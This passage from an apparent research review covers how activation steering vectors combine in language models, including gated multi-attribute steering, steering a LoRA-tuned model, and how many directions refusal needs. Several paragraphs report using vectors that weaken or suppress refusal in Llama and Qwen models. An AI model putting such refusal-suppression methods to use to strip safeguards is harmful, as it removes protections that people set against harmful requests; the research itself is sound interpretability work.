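Some of that variation may come from measuring length in tokens. Suppose an English answer has 200 tokens and a concise version has 50, a reduction of 75 per cent. If another language needs twice as many tokens for the same content, its concise version has 100, a reduction of only 50 per cent from the original English answer. This could make some languages look harder to combine with conciseness. It doesn't explain why steering did worse than prompting, because the measure affects prompted answers in the same way.

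Kang and colleagues also combined language steering with a vector that weakens refusal. On average, this combination scored higher than prompting in every model. So did a combination of all three vectors, although its results varied more. Prompting was easy to beat, because the models often refused when a prompt asked them to drop their restrictions. The scores therefore show that the vectors can work together, but not that each keeps its full effect.

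The cosines between the language and behaviour vectors were close to zero, and Kang and colleagues suggest this may be necessary for vectors to combine well. Language and conciseness, the less successful pair, had a slightly positive cosine in late layers. In one model, a second vector made language steering worse only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with it in late layers. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

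A cosine measured at one layer may also be the wrong quantity when the vectors act at different layers, because the layers in between may change the first vector's direction. A more direct measure would compare the second vector with the change that the first has produced in the activation at the layer where the second is added.

### Training vectors not to interfere

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, trained several vectors together. Each vector v has a gate g, a number between 0 and 1 that the method calculates separately for each token:

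h ← h + g₁(h)·v₁ + g₂(h)·v₂ + g₃(h)·v₃

Training moves activations from undesirable answers towards those from desirable ones. One penalty discourages the gates from opening on desirable answers, and another keeps most gates nearly closed on undesirable ones. A third discourages overlap between the vectors. After steering, the method restores each activation to its original length.

The vectors targeted truthfulness, toxicity and bias in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on the three multiple-choice tests rose from 48–52 per cent to 58–62 per cent, higher than with any of the other steering or fine-tuning methods in the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and measured accuracy on the truthfulness test:

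| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 49.9% |
| Full method | 61.9% |
| Without restoring the original length | 59.9% |
| Without the penalty on overlap | 59.7% |
| Without the penalty on opening most gates | 58.1% |
| Without the penalty on changing good answers | 57.4% |

Removing the penalty on overlap reduced the method's gain by 2.2 points, less than a fifth of the total. Removing either penalty on the gates reduced it more. For these three attributes, choosing where each vector acts mattered more than keeping the vectors at right angles. However, the differences are small and come from one test.

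The gates also reduce the total amount of steering. On toxic text, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the other two averaged 0.14. If the three vectors had equal lengths and were at right angles, gates at those values would move an activation by 0.64 times the length of one vector, compared with 1.73 times if every gate were fully open. Because the method reduces both overlap and total displacement, its success doesn't show which of the two limits ordinary steering.

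In free-text tests, the team trained for up to five qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, and used GPT-4o to compare answers. Going from one quality to four increased the new method's lead over an ordinary steering method by 9 percentage points. The lead could have grown because the ordinary method got worse, even if the new one did not improve.

### Steering a fine-tuned model

Nguyen and colleagues also applied their vectors to a model they had fine-tuned with LoRA for the same three attributes. If the two interventions worked independently, their gains should roughly add up. The table gives the gains over the original model in percentage points.

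| Test | LoRA alone | Steering alone | Sum of the two gains | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 4.1 | 12.0 | 16.1 | 11.6 |
| Toxicity | 7.4 | 9.5 | 16.9 | 14.7 |
| Bias | 5.5 | 8.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |

For toxicity and bias, combining LoRA and steering gave nearly 90 per cent of the sum of their separate gains. For truthfulness, the combination did slightly worse than steering alone. All the scores were below 65 per cent, so the top of the scale can't explain the shortfall. LoRA and steering may have corrected many of the same answers, which would have left the second intervention less to fix. Comparing the answers each one corrected would show how much of the shortfall comes from this overlap.

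The team also trained a separate LoRA for each attribute and then merged them, which gave scores 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than training one LoRA on all the data. This loss was far smaller than the one van der Weij and colleagues found when they merged steering vectors. The models, behaviours and tests all differ, so this doesn't show that LoRAs are generally easier to combine.

### When one behaviour needs several directions

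Steering a single behaviour may also take more than one vector. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested this for refusal in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, using one, two, three or five directions at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They define a behaviour's "steering dimensionality" as the smallest number of directions that can reliably induce and suppress it, beyond which extra directions add little. They counted an answer as a success only if it showed the intended change and stayed coherent.

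One study distinguished safety refusal, where a model declines a harmful request because of its training, from general refusal, where it declines even harmless requests, for instance because a prompt tells it to. One direction was enough to control safety refusal in both models, and adding more made little difference, but even five directions did not reliably control general refusal. Directions found for safety refusal also had little effect on general refusal, although the two produce similar text.

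Wang and colleagues suppressed refusal in Qwen2.5 3B less successfully with three or five directions than with fewer, and the answers were less coherent. They suggest that the extra directions also carry information that the model needs for other abilities. In Llama, inducing general refusal got little easier beyond three directions, and suppressing it remained ineffective with all five. A steering ceiling can therefore remain when more directions are added, either because they damage the text or because they still miss much of the behaviour.

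These results come from two fairly small models, with 50 requests in each test. For safety refusal, the researchers also found that different ways of computing a direction could give distinct vectors with similar effects. If other behaviours also have several equally effective vectors, an experimenter combining two behaviours could choose the pair of vectors that overlaps least. That would reduce interference without extra training, but the total displacement would still grow with each vector added.
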